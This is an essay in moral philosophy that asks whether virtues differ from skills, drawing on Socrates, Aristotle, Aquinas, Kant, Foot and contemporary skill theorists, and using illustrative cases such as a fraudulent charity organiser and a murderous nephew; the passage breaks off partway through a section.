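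R. M. Hare, an internalist, argues in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that people sometimes use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. When the brother calls his act wrong, he may only mean that other people call it wrong. This describes someone who repeats moral opinions to fit in well enough, but an amoralist might also disagree with everyone around him. He could conclude after careful thought that eating meat is wrong, in a town where nobody else thinks so, and still order a steak. He is not reporting his neighbours' opinion. David Brink, an externalist, argues in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989) that we should take the possibility of such a person seriously.

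Michael Smith defends a weaker internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He holds that someone who judges an action right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. This allows for weakness of will and for people too depressed to act. He also points out that when good people change their minds about what is right, their motivation usually changes too. If an argument persuades a voter that she should support the other party, she typically becomes inclined to vote for it. An externalist can explain this by saying that she wants to do whatever is right. Smith replies that this explanation makes her too concerned with rightness itself, whereas a good person cares directly about things like her family's welfare and the fair treatment of others.

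The best externalist answer is that a person can want to do what is right and also care about other things for their own sake. A man whose love for his sick wife has faded may keep nursing her because he thinks it is right, and this does not seem like a fault in him. The desire to do right could also explain how a person comes to care about something new, which she may later value for its own sake.

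The externalists seem to have the stronger argument, because the brother can understand perfectly well why his act was wrong. But Socrates would still have a problem if the internalists were right, because they usually claim only that moral judgement brings *some* motivation, and envy may be stronger. The brother could feel a little reluctant and spread the rumour anyway.

### Good for whom?

Socrates would instead say that the brother is ignorant of his *own* good, because by wronging his sister he has harmed himself more than her. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates argues that doing injustice is worse for a person than suffering it, and in the *Republic* he compares justice to the health of the soul. If this is true, the brother has made the same kind of mistake as the drinker who underestimates tomorrow's headache, though a much worse one.

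The answer depends on whether what is good for the brother is the same as what is good all things considered. Socrates' argument that no one errs willingly starts from the fact that people want what is good for *them*. It applies to justice only if acting justly is always best for the person who does it.

Suppose an executor finds £50,000 in a dead man's house. His heirs don't know about the money, and she could keep it without any risk of discovery. If injustice damages her soul more than the money could benefit her, knowing her own good would lead her to hand it over. If it doesn't, the same knowledge might lead her to keep the money. By the standard of her own good, that wouldn't be a misuse of her knowledge, even though she would be robbing the heirs.

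In Book II of the *Republic*, Glaucon presses this objection with the story of a ring that makes its wearer invisible, and most of the dialogue is an attempt to answer him. The argument in the *Euthydemus* is not enough to answer him, because Socrates and Cleinias start from everyone's wish to prosper and don't discuss what a wise person should do when he could prosper at someone else's expense.

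## What separates practical wisdom from cleverness?

Socrates hoped that knowing what is good would be enough to make a person pursue it. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that Socrates was wrong to think the virtues are forms of practical wisdom, but right that nobody has them without it. For Aristotle, nobody can put practical wisdom to bad use, because only a person who already wants the right things can have it. A bad person can still have cleverness, the ability to find effective means to any end.

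### Aristotle's division of labour

According to Aristotle, virtue makes us aim at the right target, and practical wisdom makes us take the right means to it. Cleverness lets us hit whatever target we set ourselves. He praises it when the target is noble, but when the target is bad he calls it "mere smartness" ("ruthless" in another translation). Practical wisdom requires cleverness but is not the same thing, so a kind man who never works out how to help anyone is not practically wise.

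In *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills*, Stichter retells Rosalind Hursthouse's good example of what such a man lacks. A child is drowning in a fast river, and two people want equally to save her. One man jumps straight in and swims after her, but he can't keep up with the current. The other, who is wiser, runs along the bank until she is well ahead of the child, and only then jumps in.

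Practical wisdom depends on virtue, because reasoning about what to do has to start from some view of what is best. Aristotle thinks only a good person sees this starting point clearly and wickedness distorts it. Pleasure and pain don't affect anyone's belief about the angles of a triangle, he says, but they can make us lose sight of what is worth doing. For example, a manager who has grown used to flattery may no longer see why he should ask his staff for honest criticism.

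Aristotle's division makes practical wisdom sound like cleverness in a good person, but he also says that practical wisdom concerns the good life as a whole and involves a true grasp of the end. These remarks are easier to reconcile if finding the means includes working out what an end amounts to in a particular situation. For example, a generous woman whose friend wants to borrow money for gambling has to decide what generosity requires. She already has the end of being generous, but working out what it requires here is different from finding a bus route to a known destination.

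### The same plan for relief and for fraud

Suppose a woman organises a campaign to help families after a flood. She decides to raise £200,000, works out which donors to approach first, recruits forty volunteers and gets water pumps to the right villages. Two years later she uses the same methods to raise £200,000 for victims of a flood that never happened, and keeps the money. She plans as well as before, predicts just as accurately who will give, and deals with a suspicious journalist as calmly as she once dealt with a broken-down lorry.

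Aristotle accepts that, in one sense, she deliberated correctly the second time. He says a clever bad man achieves what he set out to do, though he gets himself a great evil. But excellent deliberation in the full sense must succeed in relation to the end of human life, not just an end someone happens to have.

The campaigns' different ends don't show that she was practically wise during the first one. She may have chosen flood relief only because it would look impressive on a job application. In that case she was clever both times, and only her goal changed. Or perhaps she really did care about the families, and stopped caring as she got into debt. Then she may have lost her practical wisdom but kept her cleverness. The accounts of the first campaign would be the same in either case.

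A wise organiser and a merely clever one would differ in what they treated as a reason. If an elderly donor offered money needed for next month's rent, the wise organiser would refuse it. The clever one might also refuse, because a newspaper story about a ruined pensioner would damage the campaign, but she would take the money if nobody was going to find out. If another charity had already supplied enough pumps, the wise organiser would stop asking for them, whereas the clever one would carry on until she had her £200,000.

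The two organisers may notice the same things. As Stichter points out, following Hursthouse, a generous person must be able to see what other people need, and someone who wants to exploit them relies on the same ability. The fraudster may know better than anyone that the pensioner is lonely and finds it hard to say no.

Hursthouse worries that practical wisdom might be nothing more than technical deliberation aimed at the right end. The case of the pensioner who offers the rent money suggests that it is more than that. A very skilled planner whose only goal was to help flood victims would have no reason to refuse the money. If we gave her a second goal of not ruining donors, she would still have to decide how much a donor's hardship matters compared with a flooded house, and adding more goals would not settle that.

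### How could anyone acquire wisdom and virtue?

Aristotle says that nobody can be good in the strict sense without practical wisdom, or practically wise without moral virtue. This looks circular, because if a person needs each to get the other, it seems she can never get either.

The standard reply is that virtue and practical wisdom develop together from something less than either. Aristotle thinks people are born with "natural virtues", so one child is bold and another fair-minded. Without reason these qualities can do harm, and he compares them to a strong body that moves without sight and falls heavily. People then develop through practice, becoming just by doing just actions. A girl who shares a cake because her father tells her to doesn't need wisdom of her own. After a few years she may no longer mind sharing, and she may also see for herself that her brother should have the bigger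 piece today because he missed lunch.

In the meantime she relies on her father's wisdom. Aristotle considers whether someone could always rely on another person's wisdom, since we can follow a doctor's advice without learning medicine. He answers that a good person has to choose good actions herself, and for their own sake. Learning to do this takes time. Young people can excel at geometry, he says, but nobody expects them to be practically wise, because they lack experience of particular situations.

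This reply explains well enough how someone could begin, but it doesn't explain how we know which ends are right. A pickpocket can bring up his daughter by the same method. If he praises her first thefts and teaches her to notice careless tourists, then by the time she is twenty the point of stealing may seem as obvious to her as the point of sharing does to a girl raised to share. Aristotle would say that wickedness has deceived her about the starting point, and she might say the same about him. To show that she is mistaken, he needs an account of what is good for human beings. He offers one in Book I, but it needs independent support, because habituation can make either end seem right.

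### Aquinas on aptness and use

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, in *The Summa Theologica* (1947 edition), distinguishes skill from virtue more sharply. He uses "habit" to mean a settled quality that prepares someone to act in a certain way. Some habits give a person only an *aptness* to act well, while others also make the person use that aptness rightly. Grammar, his example of the first kind, enables a man to speak correctly but doesn't make him do so, and a grammarian may still make a grammatical mistake. Justice is of the second kind because it makes a man willing to act justly and makes him do it.

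Aquinas doesn't explain why the grammarian makes the mistake. If the grammarian was tired, the example shows only that his skill can fail, and a just person presumably has lapses too. The example works better if he makes the mistake on purpose, like the person in Foot's example who deliberately misspells a word.

Aquinas holds that a habit like grammar or metalworking makes someone a good grammarian or a good smith, but not a good man, because the will sets a person's other powers to work. Whatever makes someone act well, rather than just giving them the ability to, must therefore belong to the will or to a power that the will moves.

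Aquinas applies this distinction to craft and to prudence, his word for practical wisdom. We praise a craftsman, he says, for the quality of his work, not for the will with which he does it. Likewise, whether a geometer is cheerful or angry makes no difference to his proof. So craft gives only the aptness for good work, and a craftsman needs moral virtue to make good use of it. A builder may know exactly how deep the foundations of a house should go, but he needs justice to keep him from saving money on them when the customer will never see them.

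Prudence gives both the aptness for good work and its use. In *Summa* I-II, question 57, *The Distinctions Among the Intellectual Virtues*, Aquinas argues that ends play the same role in reasoning about action as first principles play in a proof. Just as a geometer needs to understand the principles, a prudent person needs to be well disposed towards the ends, which requires upright desires. Aquinas uses this to explain the voluntary-error test: deliberate mistakes are worse for prudence because prudence, unlike a craft, includes an upright will.

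Aquinas also accounts for people like the fraudulent organiser. In *Of Prudence, Considered In Itself*, a later part of the *Summa*, he says that we can speak of a "prudent robber", who finds suitable ways of committing robbery, but that this is false prudence. A prudent sailor or businessman has true but incomplete prudence, because he reasons well about only one part of life. Complete prudence concerns the whole of life and requires a person to carry out what she has judged best. Someone who judges well about her life but fails to act also has incomplete prudence. Aquinas thinks that only the wicked fail in this way, which seems harsh when applied to the lung specialist who smokes.

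Aquinas holds that prudence presupposes upright desires. Natural reason, not prudence, sets the ends of the moral virtues, through a basic grasp of moral principles that he calls *synderesis*. Prudence works out the means. It therefore gets its good direction from something other than skill in reasoning, so there is some truth in the complaint that Aquinas has simply reserved the word "prudence" for cleverness in good people.

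But Aquinas also claims that bad desires spoil people's judgement, and he quotes a line from Exodus about bribes blinding even the prudent. An official who has accepted money from a builder may sincerely come to think the builder's application is the strongest. If this happened to everyone, a bad person could never keep the judgement of a prudent one. It seems to happen only to some people, though, and an organiser could commit fraud while seeing clearly that she shouldn't.

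### Is practical wisdom itself a skill?

For Aquinas, practical wisdom is not a skill. Philosophers now disagree about whether it is. The University of Birmingham's Jubilee Centre (2023), which studies character, reports that some researchers are trying to fill in Aristotle's account, while others want to replace it with a more unified model of ethical expertise.

In *Wisdom as an Expert Skill*, Swartwood argues that wisdom is the same kind of achievement as an experienced firefighter's ability to make decisions. He thinks both are forms of understanding how to conduct oneself in some area of life. A person with this understanding can reliably identify which features of a situation call for which response, given the goals of that area, and how to overcome anything in herself that gets in the way. A good dog trainer sees that a nervous dog needs a treat when it makes eye contact, and she knows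 how to manage her own fear and tiredness. Wisdom is the same ability applied to how to live, all things considered. When Tamika's friend lies to her, in Swartwood's example, she recognises that she should confront him gently but directly.

This model makes wisdom look attainable. Research on firefighters and chess players suggests that experts often see what to do because they recognise a pattern from earlier cases. Swartwood thinks wise people combine such intuitions with deliberation.

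His definition seems to leave something out, however, because an ability to *identify* the right response doesn't include giving it. The fraudulent organiser might be very good at advising Tamika, and might know just as well what she ought to do about her own donors. Aristotle calls sound judgement of this sort "understanding", and says that it only judges, whereas practical wisdom issues commands. Swartwood might reply that being motivated to do the right thing is connected with working out what it is, a possibility he explicitly leaves open. But he would then have to explain the organiser, who seems to work out the right thing to do without being motivated to do it.

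Stichter thinks that much of what people call practical wisdom is ordinary expertise, including the ability to read a situation and foresee consequences. But he denies that wisdom itself is a skill, because the end of a skill is essentially fixed. A tennis player, for example, tries to win. If she stops to help at a car accident, knowing that she will miss her match, she has judged correctly that lives matter more than tennis, but this doesn't make her a better tennis player. Similarly, someone could be an expert in deceptive advertising and thoroughly committed to it, but if he acquired practical wisdom, he would see that he ought to stop.

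Swartwood answers this kind of objection with the example of a firefighter, in a passage that Stichter quotes. A firefighter has to protect the crew, the public and people's property, and must sometimes decide which goal matters most. Stichter replies that these goals are still fixed, even though there are several of them. A firefighter weighing them against each other doesn't need to ask whether fighting fires is worthwhile.

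Stichter is right about firefighting, but the comparison may be unfair to Swartwood. When the tennis player stops at the accident, her choice is still part of living well, even though it takes her outside tennis. If wisdom is skill at living well, part of its purpose is to weigh tennis against saving lives.

Tsai, who defends a skill theory in *Wisdom*, argues that experts can and should deliberate about final ends. This is plausible for some skills. A doctor treating a ninety-year-old violinist may have to decide whether good health for him means a longer life or steadier hands. But she isn't asking whether health is worth having. And "living well" is too vague an end to give much guidance to someone who doesn't yet know what a good life contains.

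Other philosophers therefore say more about what a wise person knows. Hacker-Wright, in *Skill, Practical Wisdom, and Ethical Naturalism*, ties practical wisdom to a conception of the human good. He leaves open whether a good life has one dominant end, but thinks it would need subordinate ends even if it did. Miller (2025) holds that practical wisdom needs substantive knowledge as well as know-how. Stichter takes his account of this knowledge from Susan Wolf, who argues that knowing the value of one thing means knowing its value compared with everything else. For example, a person who knows what money is worth knows when to give it away to keep somebody safe, so she must also know what safety is worth.

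Stichter thinks all the virtues draw on a single body of knowledge. He explains how a person can be kind but not brave by noting that she may know she should risk her life for something and still be unwilling to do it. So wisdom, as he describes it, doesn't guarantee that a person will use it well. It differs from skill because it judges ends, and she could judge ends perfectly and still ignore her own judgement. Aquinas, by contrast, thought that prudence differs from craft because it involves upright desire.

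### What feedback could teach someone to judge ends?

Stichter also objects that people need feedback to improve a skill. A tennis player who practises two hundred serves in an afternoon sees where each one lands. Acting well, all things considered, is such a broad target that people have trouble telling whether they are getting closer to it. They also choose a career or a spouse only a few times in their lives and never find out how the alternative would have gone.

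Another difficulty is that feedback usually measures success by an end the learner already has. The fraudulent organiser gets excellent feedback, because she can see whether the money arrives. This will make her better at fraud, but it won't help her judge whether she should commit it.

Some experiences seem to teach people about ends. A man may work for fifteen years to become a partner in his firm, then find that he dislikes the job and hardly knows his children. His disappointment is some evidence that he wanted the wrong thing. Contentment is weaker evidence of having wanted the right thing, especially when getting it harmed other people. The organiser may enjoy her money, but she would learn more about her ends from the people she cheated than from her own feelings.

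Aristotle recommends listening to older and experienced people even when they can't prove what they say, because experience "has given them an eye". This is sensible if they are the right people. Stichter warns that someone can work hard to live up to a thoroughly corrupt morality. He cites Nancy Snow's observation that false beliefs about women and enslaved African Americans often benefited those who held them. A slaveholder who asked his neighbours whether he was living well would probably have heard that he was. The people he enslaved could have corrected him, but speaking was dangerous for them, and he had little interest in listening.

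So other people's complaints can teach someone about her ends only if she already cares about those people to some extent. Otherwise a complaint is just another problem to manage, like the suspicious journalist. This supports Aristotle's view that wisdom needs some virtue to start from.

The need for feedback is also a problem for Stichter's own account. He says that people gradually learn what is valuable through experience, but experience can teach them this only if they can discover their mistakes. Narrower targets would help, because someone who tries to comfort a friend can often see at once whether it worked. In a later paper, Stichter (2023) suggests that wisdom may come from several interrelated skills rather than a single one. If these include listening to people and foreseeing how they will react, it is much easier to see how someone could practise them, but the organiser would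 also have needed both skills to commit her fraud.

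## Can virtues serve bad ends too?

The fraudulent organiser needed perseverance and courage as well as good planning. She had to keep telephoning donors after dozens of refusals, and stay calm while the journalist asked her which villages were under water. Both traits helped her steal, although people usually count them as virtues.

The contrast between virtue and skill assumes that virtues can't serve bad ends. Dougherty (2020), in *The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy*, lists this assumption among the common reasons for denying that virtue is a skill and calls it the "No-Bad-Ends Objection". If virtues can serve bad ends too, this way of distinguishing them from skills fails.

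### Goods that nobody can misuse

The assumption that virtues can't be misused is at least as old as Augustine's *De libero arbitrio* ("On Free Choice"), a dialogue from the late fourth century. His friend Evodius complains that people use free will to sin, and thinks God should have made it like justice, which we can only use rightly. Augustine replies that people misuse many good things. A man can do cruel things with his hands, but a body without hands still lacks something good.

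Augustine then ranks goods by whether people can live rightly without them and whether they can misuse them. Bodily goods are the least, since a one-eyed man can live rightly. The powers of the soul, including free will, are middle goods, because nobody can live rightly without them but anyone can misuse them. The virtues are great goods, which a right life requires and nobody can misuse. Augustine doesn't say where medicine belongs, but people can live rightly without knowing any, and they can misuse it, so by these two standards it would rank with the bodily goods.

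He gives two reasons for putting the virtues at the top. The first is that right reason governs every virtue, and nobody can use right reason wrongly. The second is that the work of virtue is the good use of things we could also use badly, and nobody uses a thing badly by using it well.

The second reason is hard to dispute, but only because of what Augustine means by "virtue". It implies that if the organiser's perseverance was a virtue, she didn't use it for fraud, but it doesn't show whether the trait people ordinarily call perseverance is a virtue in this sense.

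Peter Lombard, whose *Sentences* was the standard theology textbook for centuries, compiled a definition of virtue from Augustine's works. Aquinas defends it in *The Essence of a Virtue*, another part of the *Summa*. In this definition, virtue is a good quality of the mind by which a person lives rightly, "which no one uses badly", and which God works in us without us. Aquinas restricts the last clause to virtues that come directly from God, and says the rest also fits virtues acquired by practice. The clause about bad use distinguishes virtue from habits that can be good or bad, such as opinion, which is sometimes true and sometimes false.

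Aquinas considers the objection that people misuse their virtues by being proud of them. A woman who has never told a lie, for example, may despise her sister, who has told several. He answers that people can use a virtue badly as an *object*, by thinking about it in the wrong way, but not as the source of an action. The woman is proud of her honesty, but it doesn't produce her contempt. The distinction is useful because a poisoner's medical knowledge does guide what she does. But courage seems to be like the poisoner's knowledge in this respect, since the organiser's nerve helped her to deceive the journalist.

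In another reply, Aquinas considers the objection that there can be excellence in something bad, since Isaiah condemns men who are mighty at drinking wine. He answers that one of a person's lower powers may be perfect of its kind while departing from reason, but that this perfection isn't a human virtue. A man who can drink heavily without getting drunk has an unusual body, but he isn't temperate. This suggests Aquinas would say that the organiser may just be unusually hard to frighten, rather than courageous.

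### The cool villain

Kant begins *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (an older English title for the *Groundwork*) by claiming that only a good will is good without qualification. Courage, resolution and perseverance are good in many respects, but they become extremely bad when a bad will uses them. Kant says the same about moderation, self-control and calm deliberation, which he thinks the ancients were wrong to praise unconditionally. He adds that a villain's coolness makes him more dangerous and "more abominable in our eyes".

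Coolness plainly makes a villain more dangerous. A calm burglar comes prepared for the barking dog that would scare off a nervous one. It is less obvious why coolness should also make a villain more abominable. Perhaps it is because someone who kills calmly had every chance to reconsider and went ahead, whereas someone who kills in a rage had little chance to do so.

Kant disagrees with Augustine less than it seems. He describes courage and perseverance as "qualities of temperament", and in his later *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he defines virtue as a kind of strength in doing one's duty, a strength the villain lacks. Both think that something in a good person can't serve bad ends. Augustine thinks this is virtue, and he counts the will as only a middle good because it can turn either way, while Kant thinks it is a will that is already good. Neither has to count the villain's self-control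 as a virtue, but both then have to say that much of what people admire in calm, brave and determined people isn't virtue either.

### Was the murderer brave?

In *Virtues and Vices*, Foot gives the example of a sordid murder, done for money or to get rid of somebody inconvenient, that exposes the murderer to real danger. Suppose a man edges along an icy sixth-floor ledge to reach his rich uncle's window, then smothers his uncle. The murder was certainly wrong, but it seems to have taken courage.

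In *The Virtues* (1977), Peter Geach holds that courage in a bad cause is no virtue, and he would rather not call it courage at all. He thinks people need the four cardinal virtues for any large *worthy* enterprise, though according to *The Virtues by P. T. Geach*, a review of the book, courage is the only one of the four that really interests him. But a large smuggling operation also needs people who stay calm under pressure, so Geach needs another name for that quality.

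A blogger's imaginary conversation with Foot, *Philippa Foot and I Exchange Words*, takes a similar line but goes further, calling the murderer a coward because he obeys his greed and not his conscience. This seems to confuse greed with fear. Foot says that he obviously isn't a coward, and that one defect can cancel out another, citing Aquinas's remark that a blind horse is better off slow. Similarly, the nephew would have been less dangerous if he had been afraid of heights.

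Geach's view also has awkward results in war. Two soldiers on opposite sides might each crawl out under fire to drag back a wounded friend. At least one side is fighting for a bad cause, so his view may imply that at least one of them wasn't courageous, even if neither was thinking about the cause at the time. Foot later made an exception for cases like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) reports that in a 1989 essay she was willing to speak of an act of courage when the evil end is "distant from the action", as when a man saves his companions during an unjust war. This is sensible, but distance comes in degrees, and it isn't clear what she should say about an accomplice who goes out on the ledge to help the nephew back inside.

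Foot's answer differs from Geach's. She suggests that courage is a virtue because of the good it characteristically produces, but that it isn't operating as a virtue when a murderer turns it to a bad end. She compares virtue words to "poison", since arsenic is a poison even though it doesn't act as one everywhere. (Doctors use an arsenic compound to treat one form of leukaemia.) *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* (2009), a blog post, quotes the passage at length. Foot thinks this account explains why people will say that a murder "took courage" but hesitate to call it a courageous act. She doesn't conclude that courage isn't a virtue *in the murderer*, because she thinks a single bad action is too little evidence for that when his courage may often do good.

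It is a little unclear whether she kept to this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes her to mean that courage is the mastery of fear in pursuit of good ends, and Voorhoeve, a philosopher who interviewed her, also says that her account requires courage to have a good aim. If they are right, she agrees with Geach, and the nephew has no courage to turn to a bad end, although in the passage about poison she treats him as having it.

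The comparison with poison keeps a link between courage and goodness, but it does little to separate virtue from skill. Medical knowledge characteristically heals people, and when a physician poisons a patient, we could say just as well that her knowledge isn't operating as medicine. The link also depends on how people happen to use their courage. If a country spends ten years fighting a war of conquest, its soldiers' courage may do more harm than good throughout.

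Other philosophers, including Linda Zagzebski, Daniel Jacobson and MacIntyre, accept that a real virtue can serve a bad end. MacIntyre argues in *After Virtue* that a brave and devoted Nazi would have had to learn humility and charity to become a good man, but wouldn't have had to unlearn what he knew about facing danger. If we deny that he was courageous, we lose the difference between what he had to change and what he could keep. Zagzebski argues in *Virtues of the Mind* (1996) that courage can make a bad person worse overall and still bring him closer to being a very good one, since he has one less virtue to acquire.

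The drawback of this answer is that having a virtue no longer guarantees acting well with it. But it fits what people ordinarily mean by "courage" better than the others do. Henry Sidgwick observes in *The Methods of Ethics* that we commonly admire courage without considering what end it serves. For example, a mountaineer who climbs a dangerous face for no particular reason seems brave.

### Would the unity of the virtues settle the matter?

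Many ancient philosophers thought that nobody can have one virtue without the others. If they were right, the nephew can't be courageous, because he is plainly unjust.

Plato's *Laches* suggests an argument that courage can't serve bad ends. The general Nicias says courage is knowledge of what to fear and what to hope for. Socrates points out that we fear future evils and hope for future goods, and that the same knowledge covers a thing whether it is past, present or future. A doctor who knows what a fever is doesn't need a separate science for next week's fevers. So courage would be knowledge of all good and evil, and a person with that knowledge would lack no virtue. *The virtue of courage*, a set of teaching notes, calls this argument rushed and "far from cogent", but notes that it implies courage can't serve evil goals. One weakness is that courage may need only a small part of the knowledge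 of good and evil. A firefighter can know which risks are worth taking in a burning building without knowing whether she should lie to her husband.

Aristotle and Aquinas connect the virtues through practical wisdom. If moral virtue and practical wisdom require each other, and any single vice spoils practical wisdom, then anyone who fully has one moral virtue has all of them.

Courage plausibly requires some practical wisdom, since a courageous person has to judge which dangers are worth facing. It is less plausible that any single vice would spoil that judgement, because people can apparently judge well in one part of life and badly in another. A nurse who works on an infectious ward throughout an epidemic may also be mean with money. Her meanness probably affects how she sees her brother's request for a loan, but it is hard to see how it would affect her judgement about which patients need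 her and what precautions to take. Neera Badhwar argues in *The Limited Unity of Virtue* (1996) that having one virtue requires having the others only within the same area of life. On her view, the nurse could be courageous on the ward. The nephew might be courageous at work, but presumably not in his dealings with his uncle.

Some virtues also seem to depend on luck. Aristotle counts magnificence, which is spending large sums well, as a virtue, but a poor person never gets the chance to practise it. Aquinas answers that someone with the other virtues would acquire magnificence after a little practice if he became rich. This may be true, but we couldn't say the same about generosity in a mean nurse, who already has money and is still mean.

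People usually reject the unity of the virtues because it makes virtue too rare. Foot says that it is best to live boldly without being imprudent or intemperate, but that "rather few can manage that". If a single serious fault rules out every virtue, hardly anyone has ever been brave or kind. A defender can reply that *complete* virtue is rare, and that most of us have only the beginnings of it. Aquinas' remark about the blind horse concerns natural virtues, which are more dangerous the stronger they are if reason doesn't guide them. This describes the nephew well, but a defender who accepts it also grants that the nephew has something people ordinarily call courage and that it helps him commit murder, so the disagreement is now mostly about what to call it.

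Ray, in *A Fact About the Virtues*, defends Aquinas' definition against Foot without relying on the unity of the virtues. He agrees that it would be arbitrary to deny that an action is virtuous just because it is wrong. He wants to base the claim that no wrong action can be virtuous on a fact about people, Aristotle's observation that every action, like every art, seems to aim at some good. Ray thinks this is only a slight exaggeration, because we can't make sense of what a person is doing unless we see something good in its aim. He thinks we can imagine virtues serving unworthy ends mainly because we consider actions apart from the goods they aim at.

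Ray is right that people who do wrong usually want something good. The nephew wants his uncle's money, which could pay for a house or his daughter's education. But this makes the difficulty worse, since he could face danger bravely to get these good things and still commit murder. To exclude him, Ray needs an aim that is good all things considered, and an action can be intelligible without one.

### Virtues that help with any project

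Courage, patience, perseverance and self-control would have helped the organiser with her real campaign as much as with her fraudulent one. *Error and Ignorance in Ethics* quotes J. L. Mackie, who describes courage as a kind of strength that makes a person more likely to achieve "whatever he sets out to do". Philosophers sometimes call such traits *executive virtues*. Justice and benevolence are different because each is defined partly by a good aim. A just person tries to give people what they are due, and a benevolent person tries to help them.

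Aquinas divides the virtues similarly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philippa Foot*, he assigns justice to the will, but courage and temperance to the part of us that has feelings such as fear and desire. A person could train that part well and still have a will directed at the wrong things, although Aquinas would say the training is then incomplete.

The executive virtues also resemble skills in the voluntary-error test. A teacher who loses her temper on purpose, because a calm warning has failed twice, hasn't shown that she is impatient. A soldier who pretends to panic to draw the enemy into a trap isn't a coward. Both cases are like deliberately misspelling a word on the blackboard, and unlike deliberately cheating a customer.

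Virtues aren't quite skills. Someone who hasn't played chess for ten years, and doesn't want to, may still be good at it. But a man who could master his fear whenever he liked, and always lets it decide what he does, isn't courageous. So courage is a disposition and not just a capacity. Unlike medicine, which aims at health, courage also has no particular result of its own. A courageous person is one whose fear doesn't stop her from pursuing her aims, whatever they are.

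The contrast between virtue and skill conflates two differences. One is that a virtue includes motivation, and the other is that this motivation is good. Perseverance has only the first, because it makes a person keep going in a fraud as well as in famine relief.

One could object that courage is directed toward good ends, because it isn't simply a lack of fear. A man who risks his life to rescue a hat is foolhardy. If courage means facing only dangers worth facing, and no danger is worth facing for the sake of a murder, then the nephew is foolhardy too. Aristotle's account is similar. He thinks courage in the strict sense concerns death in battle, and that a courageous man faces it because it is noble to do so.

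This is a better defence than refusing to use the word. But people usually seem to judge foolhardiness by what the person himself stands to gain. The nephew was foolhardy to go out on the ledge if his uncle had twenty pounds in the bank, but if the uncle had two million, we would be more inclined to call the nephew wicked.

### The teacher who gives undeserved marks

Benevolence can lead people to do wrong, even though it and justice look safer. Ray mentions a teacher who gives a student unearned credit, which most philosophers would regard as charity leading to a bad action. Suppose a nursing student scores 38 in an exam on drug doses, where the pass mark is 50. He is in tears because he will lose his place if he fails. His teacher feels sorry for him and records his score as 50.

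Aquinas' definition implies that this wasn't real charity. That would be right if the teacher mostly wanted the student to stop crying, or wanted the class to like her. But she may care about him a great deal and gain nothing from changing the mark, and then it would be strange to say that she wasn't being kind. She was kind to him, but she put his future patients at risk and was unfair to the student who failed honestly with 48.

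In her later work, Foot holds that someone whose charity is limited only by justice isn't "less than perfect in charity", so the teacher's colleague who refuses can fail the student and still be as charitable as anyone. That seems correct, but it doesn't follow that the first teacher acted uncharitably.

Unlike the nephew, the teacher had a good end. She wanted to help someone, but she overlooked other people and the purpose of exams. Her case shows that benevolence aims at the good of the person helped, which isn't always what is good all things considered. It doesn't show that benevolence can serve a *bad* end. Socrates made a similar claim about medicine, but it is less convincing there, because a physician can lose all interest in her patient's health and keep her knowledge, while a person who loses all interest in others is no longer benevolent.

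Justice takes more people into account, and it would have stopped the teacher. But it doesn't cover everything either. A judge may order a family evicted in winter because the law is fair and the landlord is entitled to his house. The judge has done nothing unjust, though a kinder landlord might have waited until spring.

Benevolence can also correct some of its own mistakes, because concern for someone is a motive to become more competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Foot's view that a person who really wants to help others will take the trouble to learn basic first aid, and that failing to learn it shows a lack of charity. If the teacher cares about the student, she has a reason to find out what happens to nurses who can't calculate a dose, whereas the nephew's steadiness on the ledge gives him no motive to care about his uncle.

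## Can virtue itself be a skill?

Foot's point about first aid suggests that kindness often depends on skill. Some philosophers today go further and argue that kindness is itself a skill. *Virtue as a Skill*, a survey chapter by Stichter that shares its title with Annas's article, distinguishes three versions of the view. The weak version is only that virtues need skills to succeed. The moderate version is that virtues resemble skills in structure, so people acquire both in similar ways. The strong version is that virtues are skills of a certain kind.

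If the strong version is true, virtue's direction toward good ends might come from something all skills share. Or it might come from whatever separates virtues from other skills, in which case the fact that virtue is a skill would not explain it.

### The drive to aspire

Annas (2016), in *Virtue, Skill and Vice*, defends a moderate version of the view that virtue is a skill. She argues that virtue shares two features with skill, the need to learn and the drive to aspire. People learn to build houses with help from those who already can, and children learn honesty from parents, friends and books before they are old enough to question it. A learner with the drive to aspire wants to understand why the expert does things in a certain way, to act on her own understanding instead of copying, and to keep improving. An apprentice who only wants to know where to put the next nail lacks this drive.

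Annas does not think every skill involves continual improvement. According to Dougherty, her examples in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011) include building, tennis and playing the piano, but she leaves out tying shoelaces because nobody expects people to keep getting better at it.

Dougherty objects that people can keep a skill after they lose the wish to improve it. The best builder in the world could be content to stay as good as she is. She may have needed that wish to acquire the skill, but it is not part of having the skill. He adds that drives belong to people, not skills, so it makes little sense to say that piano playing has a drive and shoelace tying does not.

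Psychological research on expertise does not successfully defend Annas, because it shows only that people who stop caring about a skill will get worse at it, which is compatible with their having the skill now. *Virtue as a Skill* cites estimates that experts need about ten years, or 10,000 hours, of practice aimed at things they cannot yet do, and reports that keeping a skill takes the same kind of effort as acquiring it. A pianist who stops caring can still play the concerto tonight, even though she will play it badly in five years.

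Even if the drive to improve were part of skill, it would only be a drive to get better at that particular skill. A card cheat who practises dealing from the bottom of the pack every night wants to understand the trick, make it his own and do it more smoothly. This is consistent with Annas's view that virtue involves more than skill, mainly an orientation to the good.

She also thinks that the comparison with skill fits vice badly. Nobody studies famous cowards to become more like them, or wonders after running away whether he was cowardly enough. But this doesn't show that aspiring is naturally connected with goodness. A swindler can aspire to tell more convincing lies without aspiring to dishonesty itself, and he may well study famous swindlers.

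Annas set a higher standard in her 1995 article, where she expected skilled people to grasp principles. Stichter (2007), in *Ethical Expertise*, complains that medicine is the only skill Annas names that is supposed to meet it. That standard would rule out a plumber who learned by watching an older plumber and never worked out general principles. It might also rule out some of the nurses Patricia Benner studied, who made life-saving decisions in emergencies but often could not fully explain how they knew what to do. But it would not rule out the poisoner who can explain exactly how her drug works.

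### Tennis, surgery and a thrown chess game

Stichter (2015), in *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue*, defends the strong version. The usual objection is that a skill is only a capacity, whereas a virtue includes the motivation to use that capacity. He discusses three cases that seem to support the objection.

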